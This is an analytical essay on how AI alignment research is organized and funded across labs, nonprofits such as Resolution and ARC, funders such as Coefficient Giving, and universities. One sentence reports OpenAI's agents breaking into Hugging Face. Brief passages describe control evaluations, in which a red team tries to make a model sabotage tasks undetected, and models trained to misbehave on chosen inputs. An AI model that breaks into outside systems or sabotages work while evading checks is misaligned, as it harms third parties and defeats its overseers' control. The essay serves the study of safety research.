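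*Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that Timaeus joined with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in June 2026 to form a nonprofit called Sequent. The nonprofit, now called Resolution, plans a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets. Any of them could fail, but each might give people more confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that the system will be safe.

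Resolution combines several agendas, and a specialist gave up its independence to join that portfolio, but Resolution still specializes relative to the labs. It thinks the labs' experimental programs are unlikely to provide such confidence in advance, and it concentrates on research that might. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, has a similar view of its place in the field. Its founders, who come from cryptography and other fields, look for precise definitions of safety and for designs whose guarantees researchers can analyze before deployment. They describe this work as a complement to evaluation, interpretability and alignment training.

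Sharing an organization also brings disagreements that a single-agenda nonprofit avoids. When a group of agent foundations researchers joined Resolution, they wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they did not want to be seen as endorsing all of its other work. They had worried that its focus on automating alignment research might help make AI more capable, although their best guess was that it would not. They also expected to disagree at times with other teams' priorities. They joined partly to find out whether AI could speed up their own research.

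### When a specialist loses faith

MIRI was for years the best-known specialist in alignment theory. An old fundraising page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, describes it as a nonprofit that does "foundational mathematical research" and develops formal tools for designing and analyzing general-purpose AI systems. In January 2024 MIRI announced it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe.

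Its recent work is very different. Through the mentorship program SPAR, its researcher Aaron Scher proposed a project on how governments could monitor AI chip production under an international agreement. MIRI has also promised to hold a march on Washington if 100,000 people sign up.

Specialists are often reluctant to stop, but MIRI shows that one can give up its agenda without closing. It could use its name, staff and supporters for something else. But the field lost the technical work that Krakovna had valued for its unusual assumptions, and under field-level balance no other organization had a duty to replace that work. Agent foundations research is now done at Resolution, but that is because a few researchers and a funder wanted it to be.

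A mixed organization might not have done better. MIRI had lost confidence in the whole field's chances as well as in its own agenda. A mixed organization with the same opinion would not have had a more promising alignment project to move its researchers to.

### The call for more organizations

If each specialist pursues only one agenda, a wide range of research requires many specialists. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn argued for founding more organizations, shortly after starting one himself, Apollo Research. His main argument was that established organizations were rejecting many applicants who could have contributed, and were growing too slowly to take them in. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as positions. The low figure counted people who could do useful work within a month of being hired, and the high one included those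 who would need up to six months and a decent mentor. Hobbhahn had no solid method for the estimate and acknowledged that, as a founder, he was biased.

Hobbhahn thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new organizations failed, because many of their staff would otherwise have done no safety research and could take their new skills elsewhere. He considered independent research a poor alternative because few people with families or established careers would accept the risk. He also rejected the view that the field needed better agendas before it needed more organizations. A new group could begin by repeating and extending other people's work, and develop its own ideas later. If new groups do this, though, they add people to existing agendas and do not widen the field's range of research for some time.

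Ben West suggested in a reply to the post that people who could found an organization could also be managers in an existing one, and would probably achieve more there. He added that large companies usually add more staff than small ones. Hobbhahn agreed that most people should not start an organization, but he made an exception for people whose agenda differed from anything existing organizations were doing, since they might have no way to pursue it there. Leahy had given much the same reason for founding Conjecture. It is a good reason for separate organizations to do speculative research in particular, since a competent manager with a conventional agenda can usually find an employer.

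Funders were cautious about new organizations. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research, wrote that new organizations often brought complications, particularly when their founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy therefore required more of someone starting an organization than of the same person seeking money for training or academic work. Singular learning theory was one of the two lines of research to which Hobbhahn would have given at least $500,000 for a year. Timaeus began work on it a month later with less than a third of that sum.

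The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since become much more willing to pay for new organizations. In autumn 2026 it invited founders to apply for up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization around it. Hobbhahn's post describes conditions in 2023, so his estimate of the shortage of places may no longer hold.

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, looks for neglected ideas instead of committing to one. It believes researchers have explored only a small fraction of the many plausible approaches to alignment, and it picks the neglected ones where it thinks it can contribute most within a fairly short time. When a reader asked why its list focused on technical alignment and included little on subjects such as governance and information security, the company replied that it considered those important too, but had deliberately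 narrowed its technical work to areas where it thought it had a comparative advantage.

Under this rule, AE Studio has less reason to continue with an approach once other groups take it up, even if the work is going well. The company therefore needs staff who can change subjects often, and it may never build the deep expertise that ARC gets from years on related problems. A field could use both kinds of organization, with some trying out neglected ideas and others devoting themselves to the ideas that survive.

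### One idea and one funder

The obvious objection to specialization is that a specialized organization may depend on a single idea. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, acknowledges this risk in *Returning to ARC*. ARC's plan relies on two assumptions. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than an even chance. If the second assumption is wrong, the main project of everyone at ARC fails at once.

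Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He sees its work as a backup in case existing methods stop working before AI surpasses people across the board, which he thinks is 20–30% likely. He thinks it makes sense for many people to concentrate on mainstream research, as most others do. ARC can leave that work out only because other organizations are doing it.

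A 90% chance of falling short may be acceptable for a field even if it is alarming for one organization. If ten organizations each had a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. Christiano also thinks that if ARC's bet is wrong, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, because the bet is specific enough to test. Many long shots are too vague to test, and a specialist pursuing one could go on for years without learning that it had failed.

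In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gave one of the main arguments against working on such a project. He thinks it's fairly likely that AI takes over even though existing methods could have worked in principle, because developers don't apply them well enough. In that case, another good researcher might contribute more to core research than to ARC. This objection is about how many people in the field should work on long shots, and it would apply equally if they worked inside labs.

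Specialized organizations can become less dependent on one idea as they grow. Timaeus diversified once it had more staff and money, and ARC expects to branch out if it becomes large enough, eventually combining theory with experiments. Conjecture, by contrast, dropped most of its agendas when money was short. A small organization may need to specialize to have enough people on one agenda, but that reason may no longer apply once it grows.

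Dependence on one funder is a separate problem. Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*) and provided the first $10 million for MAISI. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in theoretical work, both organizations could run short of money at the same time, despite their different agendas. But a nonprofit with a mix of research and only one funder would be just as exposed. AE Studio has income from its clients, and MAISI is looking for other donors, so a specialist can reduce this risk without taking on a second agenda.

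## The case for letting funders hold the balance, and where the money comes from

Supporters of this third position want funders to balance core and speculative research across the field. They don't ask each organization to hold a mix, but they also don't trust specialized organizations to add up to a sensible one by themselves. In their view, a lab could do almost nothing but core research, and a nonprofit could stake everything on one theory, without harming the field, as long as funders watched the whole field and paid for what was missing. Funders see proposals from many groups and can pay for a new organization when no existing one wants the work.

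The idea comes from *Worldview Diversification*, a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of beliefs, partly about facts and partly about values, that favors one kind of giving. One worldview might favor helping people who are poor today, another reducing the suffering of farm animals, and another preventing catastrophes that would affect all later generations. Karnofsky proposed putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder found highly plausible, rather than giving everything to the likeliest one. The argument requires both great uncertainty about which worldview is right and strongly diminishing returns to money spent on any one of them.

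Karnofsky was choosing between causes, but his reasoning also applies to research agendas. One researcher may believe that present training methods will keep working as models improve, while another believes they will fail. To do good work, each has to take their own belief seriously for years. A funder that finds both beliefs plausible can fund both researchers.

Coefficient Giving already does something like this. In its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking describes funding of $160 million for Resolution, whose theoretical bets could all fail, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose work on AI control is mostly core. Neither grantee has to do the other's research. Most of the funder's AI teams hedge across a range of dates when AI might transform the world, while one team plans only for this happening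 within a few years.

Holding the balance need not cost a large funder much. In the divided field imagined at the start, the labs doubled in size and the speculative share fell from 10% to 6.7%. A funder could bring it back to 10% by paying for about 62 more speculative researchers outside the labs. At $300,000 each with overheads and computing (an invented figure), they would cost about $19 million a year. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, up from $168 million in 2024.

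The calculation assumes that the funder knows how much speculative work the labs do, that 62 suitable people are available, and that the labs don't react. After doubling, the labs still have 28 speculative researchers. If they move those people to core work because a funder is filling the gaps, the funder needs about 93 new researchers instead of 62, at a cost of $28 million, and some of that money only replaces what the labs used to spend on speculative work.

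### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the clearest attempt so far to fill gaps through an open competition. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after review by experts and a moderation board. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged about £450,000.

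The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, including what a system should be able to remember. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training) whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. If the optimizer works on large models, developers could better predict what kind of model a training run will produce. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another part, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

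Few labs would have hired these people to work on these questions, and most would probably not have left their posts to found a nonprofit. A competition can fund them in the posts they already hold. It is less clear how well this one served long shots. UK AISI judged every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. A project that will probably fail can still be feasible, because the team can carry out the work, but a mathematician who hopes to find the right definition of agency in ten years would struggle to show that the result was actionable.

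AI companies are among the backers. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. OpenAI presented its grant as a complement to its own alignment work, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

In February UK AISI announced that applications for the next round would open in the summer. It has since closed applications and considers a similar program "unlikely" in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason in the notice. In June, UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and two colleagues from the alignment team that ran the fund co-founded Resolution. Their departure may be related to the missing round, but that is a guess.

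This is awkward for a lab that points to outside funds to explain why it does little speculative research. The fund it helped to pay for did what it promised only once. A researcher with a new idea in the autumn of 2026 could not apply, nor could any of the roughly 740 applicants rejected the first time try again. A lab that wants others to do this work could promise a yearly sum for five or ten years instead of making a single grant, which would let a fund keep its staff and announce its rounds in advance.

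Theoretical alignment research still has funding, however. Resolution's grant is more than four times as large as the Alignment Project's first round. But Resolution is one employer with a few research directors, while the Alignment Project funded 60 separate teams. Resolution can pass on a small part of its grant to researchers elsewhere.

### What Coefficient Giving asks for

A funder can wait for proposals or announce what it wants. Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 areas of technical safety research in a request for proposals. It put a star beside its favorites and a dagger beside areas for which it would have a high bar. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and preferably choose one with a star.

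The starred areas included control evaluations, searches for inputs that lead a model to break its developer's rules, and tests in which researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave on certain inputs to see whether current safety methods catch it. Researchers can begin all of this work on existing models, and most of it is core research or close to it. Open Philanthropy required proposals for control evaluations to include tasks that resemble valuable work but give a malicious model a chance to do harm, a blue team that tries to get the tasks done safely, and a red team that tries to make the model sabotage them without getting caught.

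Instructions like these help a lot when someone has the right skills but no project, and much less with ideas the funder hasn't thought of. A list of areas covers the gaps grantmakers already know about. It often leaves out unusual long shots because nobody has yet explained why they would matter.

Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for founders, is more open. Coefficient Giving lists initiatives it would like to see but invites founders to propose better ones. It also pays scouts, offers a bounty for referrals and runs pitch days. *Project Tailwind* describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns", which is very close to the weakness of field-level balance that MIRI's change of direction exposed. Coefficient Giving will also consider paying for a new team inside an existing organization, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a funder can create a mix within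 an organization as well as between organizations.

Coefficient Giving's grants come in three sizes. Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million pay for 9 to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team. Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million last 18 to 36 months. Coefficient Giving is also willing to consider grants of $20 million to $200 million or more for founders or organizations with a very strong record. A founder whose idea goes well can apply for the next size after three months.

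### Which long shots a grant can sustain

At the invented price of $300,000 per researcher per year, these sums buy very different amounts of research.

| Grant | Amount | Researcher-years | Roughly enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, smallest | £50,000 | 0.2 | One person for under three months |
| Alignment Project, average | £450,000 | 2 | One person for two years |
| Alignment Project, largest | £1 million | 4.5 | Two people for just over two years |
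| Tailwind pre-seed, largest | $2 million | 6.7 | Four people for a year and a half |
| Tailwind seed, largest | $20 million | 67 | 22 people for three years |

University research is often cheaper, and a professor already has a salary, so the smaller grants go further there than the table suggests. They suit a mathematician who works alone, or a quick test of whether an idea is worth pursuing, but they can't support an agenda that needs a team and its own computing. A team of five, the critical mass assumed in the previous section, would use up the largest pre-seed grant in 16 months. That is long enough to find out whether the team works well together and whether the idea still looks promising after initial study, but not long enough for most speculative research to succeed. A large seed grant could support four such teams.

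Time is a tighter limit than money. Seed grants last at most three years. An agenda that needs ten years would have to win at least three renewals, probably before it had much to show. If each renewal had an 80% chance of success, even a promising agenda would have only about a 51% chance of reaching its tenth year.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied how longer, more tolerant funding affects American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research funder, pays for people instead of projects. It appoints scientists for five years, encourages them to take risks and change direction, and is fairly lenient at the first review. Scientists it doesn't reappoint get reduced support for a further period. The usual grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, has a shorter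 review cycle, pays for aims the scientist sets out beforehand, and is difficult to renew after a failure.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but had no HHMI appointment. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI scientists. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also moved further from their earlier topics and had 35% more flops, meaning papers that drew fewer citations than any of their own earlier papers.

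A funder of long shots would hope for that pattern of more great successes and more failures. But HHMI also provided more money and prestige, so the study can't separate their effects from the effect of patience. HHMI may also have spotted promise that didn't show in publication records. And it chose people who had already done excellent work in an established science. A funder of agent foundations or brain-like AGI safety has few such track records to go on, and citations are a poor guide to whether research will make AI safer.

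Even so, the result is evidence against using short project grants for speculative work. A funder could instead give a few people or small groups five years of unrestricted money, and agree beforehand that an honest negative result won't count against them. The funder would have to accept more failures that look like waste at the time.

### Money from AI companies

Until now most of this money has come from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, but that may soon change. Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion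 in charitable assets, and on the assumption that donors would spend 10% of that each year. The $40 billion covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare. Nobody knows what share would go to alignment research, but 5% would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

One of the two listings has taken place. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic sold shares at $83 and that they closed at $97.17 on November 19, 2026, their first day of trading. In September, OpenAI was also expected to list in 2026, but it may now wait until at least 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its share of the money would then come later than Berger's projection assumed.

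Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which backs the Alignment Project, warned that charitable money is hard to spend well.

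The founders pledged shares, so the value of their pledge depends on Anthropic's share price. On the second day of trading, the price fell to $87.28 in a wider sell-off of AI stocks, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). This reduced the pledge's value from about $131 billion at the first day's close to about $118 billion. The difference is 13 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

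Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that if the groups that scrutinize AI companies come to depend on fortunes made in AI, independent scrutiny will rise and fall with the companies' share prices. Redwood Research was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyze what had happened when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, and Berger doubts that it would exist without philanthropy.

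How much that matters depends on why prices fall. If AI progress stalls, alignment research becomes less urgent and the field can manage with less money. But prices could also fall because a serious accident frightens customers and legislators, and then the field would need more research just as its donors became poorer. The labs would also be short of money and would have good reason to cut the research furthest from their products, while the funders who were supposed to take it over would be cutting too. A funder can make up for the labs' cuts only if its money comes from a different source.

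Donors can reduce this risk by selling shares early, diversifying, and committing money for several years at a time. Coefficient Giving is taking a different risk. It is already helping organizations grow because it expects more donors to arrive, hiring takes time, and money is worth more to the organizations now than in two years. If the donors come late or not at all, some organizations will have grown to a size that nobody else will pay for.

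Money from the new AI donors also creates a conflict of interest. Resolution, which hopes for some of that money, chose to stay outside the labs partly so that it could say so loudly if it found only evidence that alignment is very difficult. Donors who funded it while holding most of their wealth in AI shares would be paying for research that might show their companies should stop. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit personally. Other donors could do the same, though the nonprofit's future grants still depend on the share price.

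### China

China has researchers and billionaires but hardly any funders who could balance core and speculative research. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that China's independent AI safety groups lack money more than ideas, and puts much of the blame on two laws from 2016. The Charity Law gave private giving a clear legal status but put charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Most donations go to approved causes such as health and education. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities supervise them. In the following years, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money abroad to getting 80–90% of it in China.

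Chinese charities also receive less money, about $21 billion in donations in 2023 compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total. In the United States, individuals gave 67% and companies only 7%, so a wealthy individual with unusual convictions is a much more typical donor there than in China.

Safety research in China therefore happens mostly in universities and large state-backed institutions, where it competes with other work for funding. Shanghai AI Lab, which accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese frontier safety research, also develops its own language models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains models too. Some companies also try to profit from safety services, which gives them a reason to prefer work that customers can use soon.

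ChinaTalk considers some of the state-backed work very influential, but says China lacks a place for ideas whose importance the state hasn't yet recognized. In the United States, a graduate can join a small nonprofit and spend years on a question that neither the government nor a frontier lab cares about. Much speculative alignment research began this way. Without independent funders, a country has only the mix of research its large institutions choose, and a foreign funder that notices a gap may have no legal way to fill it.

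### Too few people to judge

Funders who are free to act still need people to decide what deserves the money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post about its hiring, estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At the cost per researcher used above, $30 million pays for 100 researchers for a year.

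The shortage is not new. Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, once explained that difficulty in hiring technical grantmakers had held back its spending on technical safety. But he added that when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that the funder gets no promising applications for most of the activities it would like to support. So a funder may see a gap and still be unable to fill it. Project Tailwind is an attempt to solve this problem by finding the founders first.

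Speculative research is the hardest kind to judge, for grantmakers as much as for managers in mixed organizations. Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and the first $10 million for MAISI took 12 days from the first conversation. Applicants welcome the speed, and fewer approvals may help unusual ideas, which committees tend to reject. But two people's opinion of a field can now decide whether it has any money.

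Suppose a good but strange agenda has a 30% chance of convincing any one judge. With a single funder, it has a 30% chance of getting money. If ten organizations each decide whether to pursue it, and their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 97%. This is a serious objection to leaving the whole balance to funders, because the other two arrangements let more people approve an agenda. A funder's mistaken rejection also affects every organization that depends on that funder.

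AI safety funding is very concentrated. By the rough estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving provided over 70% of what the listed funders gave in 2025. Its share may fall to a little over half in 2026, as Longview Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation and others expand. More donors don't necessarily bring more independent judgment, though, because donors who follow the same adviser make the same mistakes. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving as part of a plan to help more donors find grants.

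Funders can hand some of the judging to other people. The Alignment Project used outside experts. Manifund, a small funding platform, gives money to regrantors, who each decide on their own what to support, and Resolution will do some regranting too. Regrantors can know a subject better than any general grantmaker, but they mostly know the people already in it. Long grants to people also help, because a grantmaker who decides once every five years has more time for each decision than one who reviews every project annually. Some funders also specialize. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* sets out a strategy of supporting only projects that might help delay or avert unaligned superintelligence, including technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems.

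In the example above, three independent funders would raise the strange agenda's chance from 30% to about 66%. This works only if they form their own judgments, and funders like to compare notes. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving compares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which has hired one of Berger's colleagues.

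## Who is better placed to do speculative work

A funder that has chosen a speculative agenda still has to decide who will work on it. Supporters of field-level balance usually say speculative work belongs outside the labs, because labs have products to improve and outsiders are freer to follow an idea. Economists have made a similar argument about science in general, precisely enough to show when it fails.

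### Freedom and direction

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models when a line of research should move from a university to a company. It assumes that a company can buy and own an idea at any stage, which sets aside Nelson's problem that companies capture only part of the value of basic research. The model focuses on who controls the research. University scientists choose their own projects and methods, while a company can tell its scientists what to do but has to pay them extra for the lost freedom.

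In the model, research goes through several stages and pays off only if every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can take a practical path, which completes the stage with probability *p*, or an alternative path, which never does. The scientist prefers the practical path with probability *α*. Having to take the other path is as bad for the scientist as losing *z* in money. Nobody knows which path the scientist will prefer until the scientist has studied the problem, and the employer and the scientist have to agree on a salary before then.

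A university never forces anyone, so it can pay *R*, which is what the scientist could earn in another profession. A company always insists on the practical path. The scientist will dislike that path with probability 1 − *α*, so the company has to pay *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*. If completing the stage is worth *W*, the expected payoffs from employing one scientist are

Company: *pW* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*

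University: *αpW* − *R*

The company's payoff minus the university's is (1 − *α*)(*pW* − *z*), so the company is the better place when *pW* > *z*. The choice of employer matters only when the scientist would rather not take the practical path. The company then gains *pW* by insisting on that path and loses *z* because of the scientist's displeasure.

An early success is worth little because many later stages can still fail, so *W* is low at first and rises as the work advances. Research should therefore start in a university and move to a company once *pW* exceeds *z*, and it should never move back. (A later formula in the paper for the moving point subtracts one salary too many, but the rule itself is correct.)

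Suppose a scientist costs $100,000 a year at a university and $200,000 at a company, the salaries Aghion and colleagues use in a drug research example. The other numbers here are invented. Each of four year-long stages has a 50% chance of success on the practical path, the final result is worth $5 million, and scientists prefer the practical path 80% of the time. The company's extra $100,000 makes up for a 20% chance of disliking the work, so *z* is $100,000 / 0.2, or $500,000. The calculation starts at the last stage and works backward, using the better payoff at each stage as the value of completing the stage before it.

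| Stage | *pW* | Company's payoff | University's payoff | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2,500,000 | $2,300,000 | $1,900,000 | Company |
| 3 | $1,150,000 | $950,000 | $820,000 | Company |
| 2 | $475,000 | $275,000 | $280,000 | University |
| 1 | $140,000 | −$60,000 | $12,000 | University |

A company that had to carry out all four stages would expect to lose money, so it would never begin. If a university carried out the first two, the research would be only just worth doing.

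The result depends heavily on *α*, how often free scientists choose the useful path. At 80%, a university pays $125,000 for each useful year of work, compared with $200,000 at the company. At 40%, a useful year costs the university $250,000, and the research isn't worth starting at either place. In general, a university can afford earlier stages than a company only if *α* is greater than the university salary divided by the company salary.

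That condition may be hard to meet. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of biologists with several job offers, which found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. If a company pays 25% more than a university, the university's scientists must choose the useful path more than four times in five, without anyone telling them to, to meet it. But Aghion and colleagues argue that companies must also pay supervisors, and that the measured gap leaves out people who would not join a company at any salary. Some of the mathematicians MAISI hopes to recruit may be among those people.

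Moving an idea from a university to a company too early can also reduce its chance of success. In an example with eight stages, Aghion and colleagues find that the best plan is to keep the first three stages in a university, which gives a 7.8% chance of completing all eight. If a company buys the idea after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the company hires only about two scientists for the second stage. But the example sets academic salaries at zero, so the university can put any number of people on each stage, which exaggerates its advantage.

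A scientist who takes the alternative path may open up a new line of research. A company will ignore that line if it is too far from a payoff to be worth company salaries, which is a reason to keep research in a university for longer. In support, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 companies with venture capital, only one of which changed its core business between its first business plan and its third year on the stock market, though they call the finding suggestive. The study covered only companies successful enough to list their shares, which had less reason than most to change direction.

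### Applying the model to alignment

In alignment research, *W* is mostly a reduction in the risk of catastrophe, which earns a lab little revenue. A manager who counts only the lab's gains will set *W* too low and reject early work that the world needs. This is Nelson's problem, and it adds to the one in the model, which strengthens the case for starting such work outside the labs.

The value of *α* is harder to guess. Many people join a lab's alignment team because they want to do what the team does, so their manager rarely has to overrule them. Universities let their computer scientists work on whatever they want, and most of them choose something other than alignment.

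Dedicated nonprofits fit neither description. They direct their researchers toward one agenda, but they hire people who already like it, and a nonprofit with only one agenda can't easily move them to another. Aghion and colleagues mention an earlier argument that focused companies can pay less than conglomerates because they are more committed to the goals their employees care about. A specialized nonprofit should have the same advantage. ARC's trial visits help it find people with a high *α* before hiring them.

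A lab can also give its researchers freedom. 3M and Google have let some employees spend a day a week on research of their own choosing. In an extension of the model, managers have to work to understand a project well enough to direct it, and they put in more of that work as the project gets closer to a payoff. A speculative team in a lab would then have the most freedom at first and lose it as its work began to look useful. The company can allow this freedom but can't promise it, so scientists who know this will still want higher pay.

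### What the labs published

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, three researchers collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept 80 papers on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse, and assigned each to the one category that fit best.

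| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies in AI systems | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms (models that researchers make misbehave in order to study them) | 1 |
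| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers. Safety by design, which includes agent foundations, mathematical guarantees of safety and whole brain emulation, contains two. The labs' speculative share was 2.5% if only those two papers count as speculative, and 26% if the 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability count too. Anthropic was calling mechanistic interpretability a big, risky bet at the time. The human feedback category also contains some speculative work, such as research on debate.

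The two zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Google DeepMind had a team working on interactions between AI systems and had released a set of tests for cooperation among them, but the search missed such work because the titles lacked the words it looked for or the first author worked elsewhere. The researchers knew of only one paper by anyone that was explicitly presented as research on control. The search also missed everything the labs kept private, which may include a lot of robustness research, since publishing a defense can help attackers.

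The researchers predicted what the labs would do next by considering whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. Training on human feedback does all three, because it makes a chatbot less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content and much more helpful. Safety by design does none of them in the short run, because the public pays little attention to it, regulators can't require a breakthrough, and a provably safe system might be less capable, at least at first.

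On this basis, the researchers expected safety by design, multi-agent safety and model organisms to progress slowly without outside money. They expected labs to take up control research if outsiders showed it was promising, and Google DeepMind's later endorsement of Redwood's work fits that prediction. But their analysis left out the values of the companies' leaders and staff. They acknowledged that Anthropic's large share of the interpretability papers might come more from its own history and values than from incentives common to all labs.

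These counts describe a period that ended more than two years ago, and they can't show who is better at speculative research. A lab may neglect work that it would do better than anyone else. Debate between advanced models is a plausible example, because it needs those models but may take years to produce useful results. In that case, an outside funder should perhaps pay for a team inside the lab, an arrangement Coefficient Giving is willing to consider. By contrast, labs had little incentive to work on agent foundations and, until recently, no obvious advantage in it.

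### Universities

Universities have far more people and subjects to draw on than any lab. Nobody knows whether the missing ideas in alignment will come from learning theory, economics, neuroscience or pure mathematics, and no lab can employ experts in all of them. A tenured professor can also spend ten years on a problem that no manager would approve, and can start without new funding for their salary.

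Academic standards can improve speculative work too. Alignment researchers have argued for years about words like "agent" and "optimization", which different people use in different senses. Referees can ask for a definition or a properly described experiment, and the argument often can't progress without one.

Doctoral students and postdocs do most academic research, rather than tenured professors, and they need publications within a few years if they want another academic job. This gives them good reason to choose questions they can answer with existing models, or a piece of a large problem that fits in one paper. Machine learning reviewers like new algorithms and better benchmark scores. An essay arguing that the field has misunderstood what a goal is may be more important than either, but it is much harder to publish. The student's supervisor may also know little about alignment.

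Academic research is also slow. A professor may need a year to win a grant and hire a student, who then needs four or five years to finish a doctorate. That pace is reasonable for someone who expects very capable AI in 2045, but not for someone who expects it in 2030.

Universities have a mixed record in interpretability. Academics developed LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. Labs and independent researchers made much of the early progress in mechanistic interpretability. Academics had the freedom and equipment to do a lot of that research on small models, but few chose to work on it.

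Funders can influence that choice while leaving scientists free to make it. In one version of the model, scientists differ in how much they dislike the practical path, and a small reward persuades those who dislike it only mildly. Persuading everyone would cost more than hiring them into a company. Grants from the Alignment Project are like the small reward. They can attract an economist whose theory of incentives is already close to an alignment problem, but they won't persuade a reluctant one to give up a favorite subject.

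### Independent researchers

An independent researcher can start on an idea the day after having it, publish it half-formed on a forum, and drop it without consulting anyone. Only whoever funds the researcher also has to find the agenda promising. Exploring this way takes few resources when the work requires mainly thought, such as trying out a new definition of agency, and some of the field's theoretical agendas began with one person.

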